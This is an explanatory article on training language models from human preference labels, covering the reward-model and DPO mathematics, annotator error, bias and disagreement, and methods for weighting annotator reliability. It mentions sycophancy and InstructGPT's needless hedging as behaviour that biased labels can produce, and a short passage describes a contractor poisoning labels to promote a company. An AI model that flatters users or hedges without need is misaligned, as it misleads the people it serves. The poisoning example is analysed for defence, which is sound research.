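# Learning from human preferences when annotators disagree, err or mislead

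## How human preference labels train a model and how they go wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning system on people's judgements of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, a rule that turns each outcome into a number, and the system learns by trial and error to make that number large. For many tasks, nobody can write such a rule. No formula measures whether a summary is fair, but most people can read two summaries and pick the better one. RLHF collects many such choices, fits a reward function to them, and trains the system on that function.

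Learning from human preferences predates today's language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces its modern form to two independent 2011 papers on what was then called "preference-based" reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the method up to deep neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and took three to five seconds to pick one from each pair. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Five years later, OpenAI applied the method to its language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that people preferred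 the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### From a label to a trained model

Preference training data consists of comparisons. Each comparison contains a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response an annotator preferred. The annotator is usually a person and sometimes another model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between people and language models. A participant asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The participant preferred the second answer. In the usual notation, the prompt is $x$, the preferred response is $y_w$ (for "winner") and the other is $y_l$ (for "loser").

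A reward model then gives each response a score $r(x,y)$. Developers commonly build it from a pretrained language model by replacing the final layer with one that outputs a single number. To connect scores with labels they need an assumption about how people choose, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

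The formula depends only on the reward gap, which is one response's score minus the other's, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt changes nothing. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess Elo ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

When the reward gap between two responses is 1, annotators choose the better one with probability $\sigma(1) = 1/(1+0.368) = 0.73$, so 27% of honest labels favor the worse one. At a gap of 3 that share falls to about 5%, and at a gap of 0 the labels split evenly.

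Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the observed labels most probable. For $n$ comparisons this amounts to minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i})-r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

Suppose 100 annotators label the same pair and 73 choose response A. If the model sets the reward gap between the responses at 1, each of the 73 labels adds a loss of $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$ and each of the other 27 adds 1.31, for an average of 0.58. Raising the gap to 3 cuts the loss on each majority label to 0.05 but raises it to 3.05 on each minority label, and the average climbs to 0.86. The best fit is a gap of $\log(73/27)$, or about 1. The 27 dissenting labels limit the size of the gap. If all 100 annotators had chosen A, widening the gap would always reduce the loss. Any process that adds or removes dissent will therefore change the reward, whether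 or not the dissent had anything to do with the quality of the responses.

Comparisons often come from rankings. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. These pairs are not independent, because one misplaced response can make up to eight of them wrong. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one pool, the reward model overfitted after one pass, so they had to process all the pairs from each ranking together.

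The last stage trains the policy, which is the model that will actually talk to users. It should earn a high reward without straying far from a reference policy, normally the same model as it stood before this stage, after training on human-written demonstrations. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

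where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two distributions over responses lie apart and $\tau$ sets the price of distance. The penalty is there because the reward model has learned only from responses of the kind the reference policy produces. Far from those, a high score may mean very little.

The exact solution of this problem, $\pi^*(y\mid x)$, is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$. Suppose the reference policy produces responses A and B equally often, and A's reward is higher by 1. With $\tau=1$, the trained policy produces A 73% of the time, as often as annotators chose it. With $\tau=0.1$, the odds of A become $e^{10}$, about 22,000 to 1. A small $\tau$ can therefore turn a modest majority among annotators into near-certainty in the model. If the reward gap had the wrong sign, the policy would favor B just as strongly.

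Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the same solution to drop the separate reward model. Solved for the reward, it reads $r(x,y) = \tau\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \tau\log Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is a normalizing constant that depends only on the prompt. In a reward gap that constant cancels. Put the remainder into the Bradley–Terry likelihood and the outcome is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons in one stage:

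$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

(Many papers write $\beta$ for $\tau$, but others in this field use $\beta$ for an annotator's reliability.) If $\tau=0.1$ and training has doubled the preferred response's probability and halved the other's, the implied gap is $0.1\times(\log 2+\log 2)=0.14$, and the loss on that pair has dropped from 0.69 to 0.63.

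DPO is simpler to run but depends on the labels in the same way. Each pair's gradient is weighted by $\sigma(-\text{gap})$, where the gap is the policy's current implied reward for the labelled winner minus that for the loser. If the policy already favours the better response by 3, a correct label has a weight of about 0.05 and a flipped one about 0.95. Wrong labels therefore have the most influence on pairs the policy has already learned to order correctly. The reward-model loss has the same property because it is the same function of the gap.

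### One reward, equally careful annotators

These formulas don't include who gave the label. The score $r(x,y)$ has no index for the annotator, which assumes that everyone has the same preferences. The same curve $\sigma$ applies to all annotators, which assumes that they follow that shared reward with equal care. Liu and colleagues call this the assumption of homogeneous feedback and note that real annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency.

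About 40 contractors labelled the data for InstructGPT, most of them English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons labelled only once. With one label per pair, researchers can't tell from the dataset whether a label reflects a slip, a prejudice or a considered minority view. At least five things can go wrong, and they need separate treatment.

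**Random error** is the mildest problem. An annotator clicks the wrong button or looks away during a two-second clip. The Bradley–Terry model allows for wrong choices when two clips are close, but it implies that people almost never choose the worse clip when the difference is very large. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic and assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, however large the gap, so that nobody picks the better clip more than 95% of the time. Under their assumption, a fit that doesn't correct for random answers shrinks large gaps the most. A true gap of 1 would come out as 0.89, but a true gap of 5 would come out as 2.8.

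With **unequal reliability**, some annotators make more errors than others. OpenAI generally told its contractors to skip tasks for which they lacked the expertise, but Ouyang and colleagues mention that some used a translation service to judge simple instructions in languages they did not speak. The likelihood gives such a label the same weight as one from a native speaker. A common fix is to multiply the reward gap by a rationality parameter for each annotator. However, a single number per person cannot represent a contractor who is excellent on English prompts but unreliable in other languages.

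Annotators with a **shared systematic bias** all err in the same direction, so taking more care would not remove it. The standard example is a preference for length. Suppose a short answer is better by 0.3, but length alone adds 0.8 to the appeal of its longer rival. Annotators then choose the longer answer 62% of the time, and collecting ten thousand more labels only makes that figure more precise. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also lists a taste for certain formatting, undue influence of a response's opening words, and sycophancy, the tendency to reward answers that flatter or agree with the user. The instructions given to annotators can also introduce bias. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that this hedging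 arose partly because they had told annotators to reward humility about what one knows.

In **real disagreement**, two annotators give opposite labels and each would stand by their own on reflection, so neither has made an error. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a text that disproportionately affects a minority group. Members of that group may judge it differently from everyone else, and one may want their labels to count for more, but averaging over all annotators doesn't give them extra weight. They conclude that no system can match everyone's preferences at once. PRISM was created largely to record such differences among its 1,500 participants from 75 countries.

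The last problem is **deliberate mislabelling**. A contractor who wants a future assistant to recommend one company's products could label honestly except on the few prompts where the company comes up, where he always marks the response that favours it as better. He would pass a screening test. InstructGPT's comparison data covered about 33,000 prompts, so corrupting 300 of them would affect less than 1% of the set and barely change its average accuracy. But his labels might be the only ones on prompts about that company.

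### Why one remedy cannot serve all five

In the earlier example, 73 of 100 annotators chose response A, and the standard fit gives a gap of 1 in A's favour. But very different groups of people could have produced that count, and for most of those groups a gap of 1 is the wrong thing to learn. The figures below come from applying the Bradley–Terry formula to invented groups.

| What lies behind the 73 labels | Gap in favour of A that one would want to learn |
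|---|---|
| Everyone shares one reward and chooses as Bradley–Terry predicts | 1.0 |
| Random error flips one label in ten | 1.3 |
| Half the annotators choose A 96% of the time; the other half guess | 3.2 |
| B is better by 0.5, but A is longer and length adds 1.5 to its appeal | −0.5 |
| 73 people want A and 27 want B, whenever anyone asks them | No single number |
| 25 people always mark B to do harm; the honest 75 choose A 97% of the time | 3.6 |

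Each method of handling unreliable or conflicting labels suits one or two causes of disagreement and can do harm when the cause is different. Taking a majority vote over more labels removes random errors, but if annotators share a bias toward the worse response, the vote will favor that response. Giving less weight to annotators who often dissent makes sense when they are guessing, but it suppresses minority views when they dissent because their values differ. Fitting a separate reward model to each cluster of like-minded annotators respects disagreement, but it would also give a group of saboteurs a model that rewards what they prefer. Correcting for a known rate of flipped labels assumes that the flips are random, which is false when a saboteur chooses which labels to flip.

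A trainer cannot tell from the counts alone which row applies. Finding out requires asking the same person the same question more than once, asking several people the same question, including items with a known answer, or knowing something about who the annotators are.

Developers have to a considerable extent replaced human preference labels with labels from AI models. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and the price of a label from a strong AI model at less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data are "high-noise and low-bias" and AI data are the reverse. The claim about AI data is better supported, since AI judges have documented biases, including a preference for their own responses. His book also lists human biases, so human data are probably "low-bias" only by comparison. A developer who switches to AI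 labels therefore exchanges random error for shared bias, which is harder to see in the data.

Training on some tasks does not need preferences, because a program can check a mathematical answer or run code and return a reward of 1 or 0. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), another survey, takes the success of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 as a sign of how much these verified rewards matter. Liu and colleagues regard them as a complement to human feedback, because an automatic check covers only a narrow part of quality and leaves out helpfulness, safety and tone. In an approach between the two, an AI judge grades each response against a checklist written for that prompt.

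Human comparisons are still used alongside these methods. Academic experiments often find AI labels about as good as human ones, but Lambert reports that leading laboratories treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. This is one author's account of a secretive industry, and he adds that the exact balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

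## Measuring how noisy and how divided the labels are

The rate at which annotators agree is not enough to distinguish errors from differences in preference. Suppose several people label the same comparisons, and two annotators picked at random agree 73% of the time. Everyone could want the same thing but independently err on 16% of comparisons. Two labels then match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $0.84^2+0.16^2\approx0.73$. The same calculation applies if nobody errs but, on each comparison, 16% of people consistently prefer the response that the other 84% reject.

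Asking the same people again distinguishes the two situations. Annotators with settled views would repeat their earlier label every time, while careless annotators would repeat it only 73% of the time, because each label has an independent 16% chance of error.

Real data will usually contain some of both. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that an annotator slips on any one label, and $d$ the share of people who hold the minority view on a comparison. If $S$ is the rate at which people agree with themselves and $A$ the rate at which two different people agree, then

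$$2S-1=(1-2\varepsilon)^2,\qquad 2A-1=(1-2\varepsilon)^2(1-2d)^2.$$

With $S=85\%$ and $A=73\%$, the slip rate is about 8% and the minority share about 9%. These are rough averages, since the formulas treat every comparison as equally hard and equally divisive. The formulas also assume that people have forgotten their first answer. Someone who remembers a mistaken answer will repeat it, which will make it look like a settled view.

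### Repeats, known answers and identities

A third check is to include questions with a known answer. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a set of human preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, kept only labels that passed its quality filters, which included an attention question with a verifiable answer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, and some of the pairs were identical. Such questions catch inattention. They can also expose a bias that all annotators share if the bias favors the wrong answer, as a bias toward length would when a short correct answer is paired with a long wrong one. They don't work for matters of taste, where no answer is known to be right.

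The table below sets these checks against the five problems from the previous section.

| Problem | Two people, same comparison | One person, asked twice | Known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Agreement falls | Agreement falls | Scattered mistakes |
| Unequal reliability | Agreement falls | Falls for some people | Those people make most of the mistakes |
| Shared bias | Little change | Little change | Everyone misses the same items |
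| Real disagreement | Agreement falls | Little change | Mostly correct |
| Deliberate mislabelling | Little change if rare | Little change | Correct, unless an item touches the saboteur's target |

All this requires a dataset that records who gave each label, such as PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Its participants, all English speakers, first completed a survey about their background, their familiarity with language models and how they wanted models to behave. They then talked with several models and scored the answers from 1 to 100. A pseudonymous ID links every score to the participant's profile. The researchers recruited census-representative samples for the United Kingdom and the United States, concentrated on value-laden and culturally controversial topics, and gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good. Participants wrote their own prompts, so few of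 them judged the same comparison, which makes PRISM better for studying individuals than for measuring how often two people agree.

Repeating questions is cheap. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, five annotators label 2,000 items each at $0.50 a label, so a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They advise at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to spot someone clicking at random but not to rank annotators. If a person's true self-agreement is 73%, an estimate from 20 repeats has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. Pooling the 500 repeats from all five annotators cuts the margin to about 4 points.

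### How much annotators agree

Raw agreement includes matches that happen by luck. Cohen's kappa is a common correction:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement one would expect if each annotator kept the same overall mix of answers but gave them at random. When the two responses appear in random order, $p_e$ is about 50%, so 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46. Kappa becomes uninformative when nearly every item has the same answer. For *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but chance agreement was also 99.5%, so kappa was zero. The set simply had too few bad pairs to show whether the annotators could recognise one.

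Experts judging long documents agree about as often as the annotators in the example above. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 labelled each of 5,651 comparisons of research reports. Pairs of experts agreed 71.4% of the time, for a kappa of about 0.43, and all three agreed on 57.8% of comparisons. Kappa was higher for law and regulation (0.50) than for the arts (0.35), which fits the idea that people agree more when they can check the facts.

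A model trained on these labels could be more accurate than 71.4%, the rate at which two experts agree, although the same paper treats that rate as a practical upper limit. If every comparison is equally contested, 71.4% agreement means that each expert sides with the majority view about 83% of the time. A model that always predicted the majority view would then match a single expert's label about 83% of the time.

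In *TaP* (2025), human annotators judged responses to 300 prompts, with ties allowed, and agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable with the 71.4%, because a tie option changes what counts as a match. AI annotators in the same study agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. Their agreement is weak evidence that they were right, since models that share a bias toward long answers would also agree.

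Average preferences can be stable even when individual annotators differ. *LLMAdBench* repeatedly splits its data into random halves and estimates preferences between ad placements in each half. The reliability of these estimates was about 0.97, where 1 is perfect. The pooled preferences are therefore reproducible, but a bias shared by all the annotators would appear in both halves and would not lower the score.

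### How much annotators agree with themselves

Repeat labels on real preferences are scarcer. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. Ten participants rejudged 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, rising to 74% where they had first called one answer "much better" and falling to 59% where they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then trained and tested their reward model only on the "much better" labels.

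Conflicts between people cannot explain these reversals, because each participant's answers were compared only with their own. In the formula for $S$, self-agreement of 68% implies a 20% chance of a slip on every label. That estimate is probably too high, because participants could also answer "about the same", and a move from a slight preference to a tie counted as a mismatch. With only 75 comparisons, the margin of error on the 68% is at least 11 points either way, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance.

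In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, annotators rated the similarity of paired responses on a five-point scale and agreed rather poorly with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement that can handle graded scales and missing ratings, was 0.37 for overall similarity. But when annotators saw a pair again after a substantial delay, with the two responses in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point. This suggests that people used the scale differently and were not rating at random. The evidence is limited for preference labels, because one point is a quarter of the scale's range and the annotators were judging similarity, not preference.

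### Where "20 to 40%" comes from

Papers on training with wrong labels often open with the claim that 20% to 40% of preference labels are noisy. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the usual range in real datasets and attributes the noise to lack of expertise, carelessness and social bias. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) says that 20% to 40% of pairs "may be corrupted or inconsistent". Both cite *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024).

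Gao and colleagues based the range on ten figures from earlier papers. Five concern AI judges and four concern reward models, and these nine run from 15% to a little over 41%. When a reward model and a human label conflict, either could be wrong, so the nine figures mix the machines' mistakes with people's. The tenth, the only one that concerns human annotators, is a range of 19% to 37% for MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions for testing chatbots.

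That human figure comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Gao and colleagues attribute it to crowd workers, but the 58 MT-Bench annotators were mostly graduate students, and the researchers considered them more skilled than average crowd workers. The researchers measured agreement, the chance that two randomly selected judges give the same verdict on a random question, so the 19% to 37% appears to be the rate at which two people disagreed.

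The rate at which annotators disagree differs from the rate at which they err. If each person errs independently at rate $\varepsilon$, two people disagree at rate $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, because exactly one of them has to be wrong. Disagreement of 19% then implies an error rate of 11%, and disagreement of 37% implies about 24%. The error rate is lower still if some annotators disagreed because they wanted different things. It could also be higher, because two people who make the same mistake agree. "20 to 40%" is a fair summary of how often judges of various kinds differ, but it should not be used in a correction formula as the flip rate of a human dataset.

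### Do the labels reflect preferences at all?

Sometimes people answer without having a preference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave close to random answers when asked the same policy question months apart. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that preference data contain many such responses and that researchers should look for them before debating how to combine labels. They are most concerned about judgements about values, and say that clear differences in quality probably do draw stable judgements.

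For evidence, they first searched PRISM for pairs of similar prompts where the same annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 24,138, or 55% of the similar pairs. But they matched only the prompts, and just 44 of these pairs had the same prompt and the same answer from the same model. A person who scores two different answers differently is doing what PRISM asked for, so the 55% is poor evidence of instability.

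The 44 exact repeats are more informative. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the content gave no plausible basis for a preference. In another 14, people seemed to have formed a judgement on the spot. For example, someone gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Because the researchers selected these cases for their large gaps, the cases illustrate kinds of instability but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

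Their second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximally harmful). Ghafouri and colleagues chose three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent in meaning, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request worded in different technical terms. The annotators had already passed attention checks, so carelessness is a less likely explanation. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and annotators rated the first reactor prompt 15 points higher on average, so some may have seen a real difference.

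Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. No one in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so here they needed another definition of inconsistency. They sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and for each annotator and theme computed

$$\text{inconsistency}=\frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance in random sets of the annotator's ratings}}.$$

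The random sets contain as many prompts as the theme. Annotators above the median counted as highly inconsistent.

This ratio can make careful annotators look inconsistent. Li and colleagues deliberately generated requests that range from harmless to dangerous. Suppose an annotator rates five privacy requests 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 by seriousness, and spreads ratings the same way in every other theme. The ratio is then about 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences. An annotator who gives every privacy request 90 and every financial request 10 gets a ratio near zero and counts as highly consistent. The ratio therefore partly measures whether people judge by topic or by the details of the request.

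The 18.6% is also hard to reconstruct. In their simulation, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote, with 50 as the threshold for harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. Seventeen of 150 prompts is 11%, but the two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the reported figure may combine them. Li and colleagues had chosen about two-thirds of the prompts from the middle of the harm range, where a different draw of five people can easily change the majority, so the same filter would probably change fewer verdicts in ordinary data.

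The more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the other, more permissive half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points, half the gap between the two halves, although Ghafouri and colleagues present the full 13 points as the effect of filtering. Li and colleagues analysed the same ratings and concluded that much of the disagreement reflects who the annotators are and what the prompts describe. For example, people with more experience of online toxicity tended to see more harm. If Li and colleagues are right, filtering by this ratio could remove a point of view along with the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

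### What wrong labels cost

To measure the damage from wrong labels, researchers need to know which labels are wrong, so they usually add the errors themselves. *B-Pref* (2021) is a benchmark of simulated robot tasks in which a program with access to the true reward plays the annotator. Experimenters can make the program err in several ways. It can flip its answer with probability $\varepsilon$, choose randomly according to the Bradley–Terry model, skip pairs where both clips are poor, or declare a tie when the two are about equally good. It can also be short-sighted and give more weight to the end of a clip. Suppose one clip earns rewards of 3 and then 0, and another earns 0 and then 2. The first has the higher total, but a short-sighted annotator that halves the weight of the earlier step scores them 1.5 and 2 and prefers the second.

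Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) report in *RIME* that, in the B-Pref experiments, flipping 10% of labels can dramatically degrade performance. They say control tasks are fragile because the system learns from few labels and its behaviour changes during training, which changes the clips it has to judge. A faulty reward model also steers the robot's behaviour, which affects what annotators see next.

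Language models have been less affected by that level of noise. Gao and colleagues studied two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model on human comparisons and treated its scores as the truth. A 770-million-parameter model then produced pairs of responses, which the large model labelled with a controlled share of errors. After training the small model on these labels with DPO, they measured its win rate, the share of test prompts on which the large model scored its response higher than the one it gave before DPO training.

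At flip rates below 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The often-repeated warning that 10 points of noise can lower performance by 30 points applies only to flip rates above 40%. The trained model still won more than half the time with 45% of the labels wrong, but less than half the time at 50%, when the labels carried no information.

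This curve has its shape because random flips shrink the margin of correct labels over wrong ones. At a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, the margin is $1-2\varepsilon$ of all labels, which is 60 in every hundred at 20% noise, 40 at 30%, 20 at 40%, and zero at 50%. Each extra 10 points of noise therefore removes a larger fraction of the remaining margin, from a third between 20% and 30% to all of it between 40% and 50%. The number of labels needed to detect the margin grows roughly with $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, so 40% noise requires about 25 times as many labels as clean data.

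Gao and colleagues also tested errors that were more common on close pairs and errors caused by random disturbances to the score. At equal error rates, all three kinds did similar harm. But none consistently favoured one kind of response, so the result doesn't cover annotators who share a preference for longer responses, or someone who deliberately mislabels pairs to promote a particular kind of response.

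*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a newer and stricter test, which compares models trained on flipped labels with a model trained by DPO on the unflipped labels. A score of 50% means the flipped labels did no harm. Judged by a reward model, DPO scored 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped and 34.5% with 30% flipped.

In experiments like these, the stated flip rate covers only the noise researchers add. If 15% of the original labels were already wrong, randomly flipping 20% of all labels would bring the share of wrong labels to 29%. This may be one reason why reports differ on how fragile DPO is. *CompassDPO* (2026) describes plain DPO as highly sensitive when researchers flipped up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), the chance of a flip depended on features of the comparison, including some related to length, and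 DPO's performance fell rapidly as flips became more common. Such errors are closer to those a shared bias produces, and they are harder to average away because they recur on the same kinds of responses.

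## Estimating how reliable each annotator is

The standard reward-model loss gives every annotator's labels equal weight. If the dataset records who gave each label, a trainer can instead estimate each annotator's reliability together with the reward, and give more weight to labels from reliable annotators.

### One number per person, or several

In the standard model, an annotator picks the better of two responses with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap. The simplest extension gives each annotator $j$ a rationality parameter $\beta_j$ that multiplies the gap:

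$$P(j \text{ picks the better response}) = \sigma(\beta_j\,\Delta).$$

An annotator with $\beta=0$ guesses at random. When the rewards of two responses differ by 1, an annotator picks the better response 62% of the time if $\beta=0.5$, 73% if $\beta=1$, and 95% if $\beta=3$. One can also think of each annotator as perceiving each response's reward plus a random disturbance and picking the response whose reward seems higher. Doubling $\beta$ then has the same effect as halving the disturbance.

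Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) use this model in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, with a separate $\beta$ for each annotator and a shared reward. In this setup, all disagreement comes from differences in care or expertise.

In *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) use a separate reliability parameter $\beta_j^{(k)}$ for each annotator $j$ and topic $k$, because the same person can be reliable on some topics and not on others. They applied the model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, which they sorted into 22 topics. With 1,500 participants, the full model would need 33,000 of these parameters, or about one for every comparison. They instead grouped the participants into 14 clusters, which leaves 308 parameters and about 110 training comparisons for each. Even if the reward gaps were known and all equal to 1,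 110 labels would be enough to estimate a $\beta$ of 1 only to within about 0.4 either way. The "teachers" in this experiment are groups of people, so a careless person in a careful group gets the group's high rating.

Reliability can also be predicted from what is known about a person. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, replace $\beta_j$ with a function of the annotator's characteristics $x$, such as age or other demographic facts:

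$$s(x)=\psi_0(x)+\gamma^\top\psi(x).$$

Here $\psi_0$ and $\psi$ are features the researcher chooses, and $\gamma$ holds the weights to be learned. For example, suppose $s(x)=1+\gamma x$, where $x$ is 1 for people with a law degree and 0 for everyone else. If the learned $\gamma$ is 1, the labels of people with a law degree follow the reward twice as closely as other people's. The function gives an estimate even for a new annotator with no labels, but it gives the same estimate to everyone with the same profile. Freedman and colleagues warn that reliability estimates could track seniority, education or cultural background, and that a system relying on them might consult some groups too rarely.

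In all these models, reliability depends on the person or the topic, and the two responses matter only through the difference in their rewards. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) criticises earlier work for this. An annotator who compares two short answers carefully may still be swayed by length when one answer is three times as long as the other.

### What it costs to ignore reliability

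Suppose response A is better than response B by 2, half the annotators guess, and the other half have $\beta=1$. The guessers choose A 50% of the time and the others choose it 88% of the time, so A is chosen in 69% of the labels. A model that treats all annotators alike then fits a gap of $\log(0.69/0.31)=0.80$.

This shrinkage does little harm to the ranking if the same mixture labels everything. A true gap of 1 becomes 0.47, a gap of 2 becomes 0.80 and a gap of 4 becomes 1.05, so the better response still scores higher. If every gap shrank by the same factor, the trainer could undo the shrinkage by lowering $\tau$, the strength of the pull towards the reference policy, since halving both the rewards and $\tau$ leaves the policy unchanged. No single factor works here, because guessers compress large gaps more than small ones. Freedman and colleagues cite a proof by Shirali and colleagues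 that no single annotator of this kind can reproduce such a mixture.

The ranking itself can go wrong when the guessers mostly label one topic. Suppose the true reward gives 2 points for accuracy and 1 for friendliness. Pairs of answers to legal questions differ only in accuracy, and pairs from casual conversations differ only in friendliness. Half the people who label the legal pairs guess, and everyone else has $\beta=1$. A single reward model fitted to all these labels gives 0.80 points for accuracy and 1 for friendliness. It therefore scores a friendly but wrong answer 0.2 higher than an accurate but cold one, although the accurate answer is really better by 1.

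### Fitting rewards and reliability together

To correct for this, a trainer puts the rationality parameters into the likelihood. If $j(i)$ is the annotator who gave label $i$, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(r,\beta)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma\Big(\beta_{j(i)}\big[r(x_i,y_{w,i})-r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big]\Big).$$

Each label now contributes to the gradient on the reward gap with weight $\beta_j\,\sigma(-\beta_j\Delta)$. At the start of training, when all gaps are near zero, a label from someone with $\beta=2$ counts four times as much as one from someone with $\beta=0.5$, and a label from someone who guesses ($\beta=0$) has no weight.

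The rewards in turn determine the reliability estimates. Suppose an annotator has judged 100 pairs for which the current reward gap is 1. If they chose the higher-scoring response 88 times, the best estimate of their $\beta$ is $\log(88/12)=2.0$. If they chose it 62 times, the estimate is 0.5.

Liu, Lu and Sun show that, for a reward that is linear in its parameters, this kind of loss is convex in the reward parameters when the reliability parameters are fixed, and vice versa. It need not be convex in both at once, so there may be several solutions. Their algorithm alternates between a gradient step on the reward and one on reliability. They prove that it converges to the true values if it starts close enough to them and the two sets of parameters interact only weakly. The proof does not cover a reward model whose layers are all being trained.

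### Scale and sign

The probability of each label depends only on the product of the annotator's reliability, $\beta$, and the reward gap. A $\beta$ of 1 with a reward gap of 2 gives the same label probabilities as a $\beta$ of 2 with a reward gap of 1. Doubling every $\beta$ and halving every reward therefore leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the trainer has to fix the scale, for example by setting one annotator's $\beta$ to 1.

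Freedman and colleagues prove a version of this for annotators who judge the same pair many times. If the trainer knows which item is better, the log-odds that an annotator picks it equal $\beta$ times the gap. Comparing annotators on that pair gives the ratios of their reliabilities, but finding the absolute values requires knowing the gap. They tested the procedure by simulating a near-guesser with $\beta=0.01$ and an annotator with $\beta=1$. The mean squared error over 100 simulations was 0.061, which they call accurate. However, they rescaled the larger estimate to 1, its true value, so the error comes almost entirely from the near-guesser's estimate, which was typically off by 0.25 or more.

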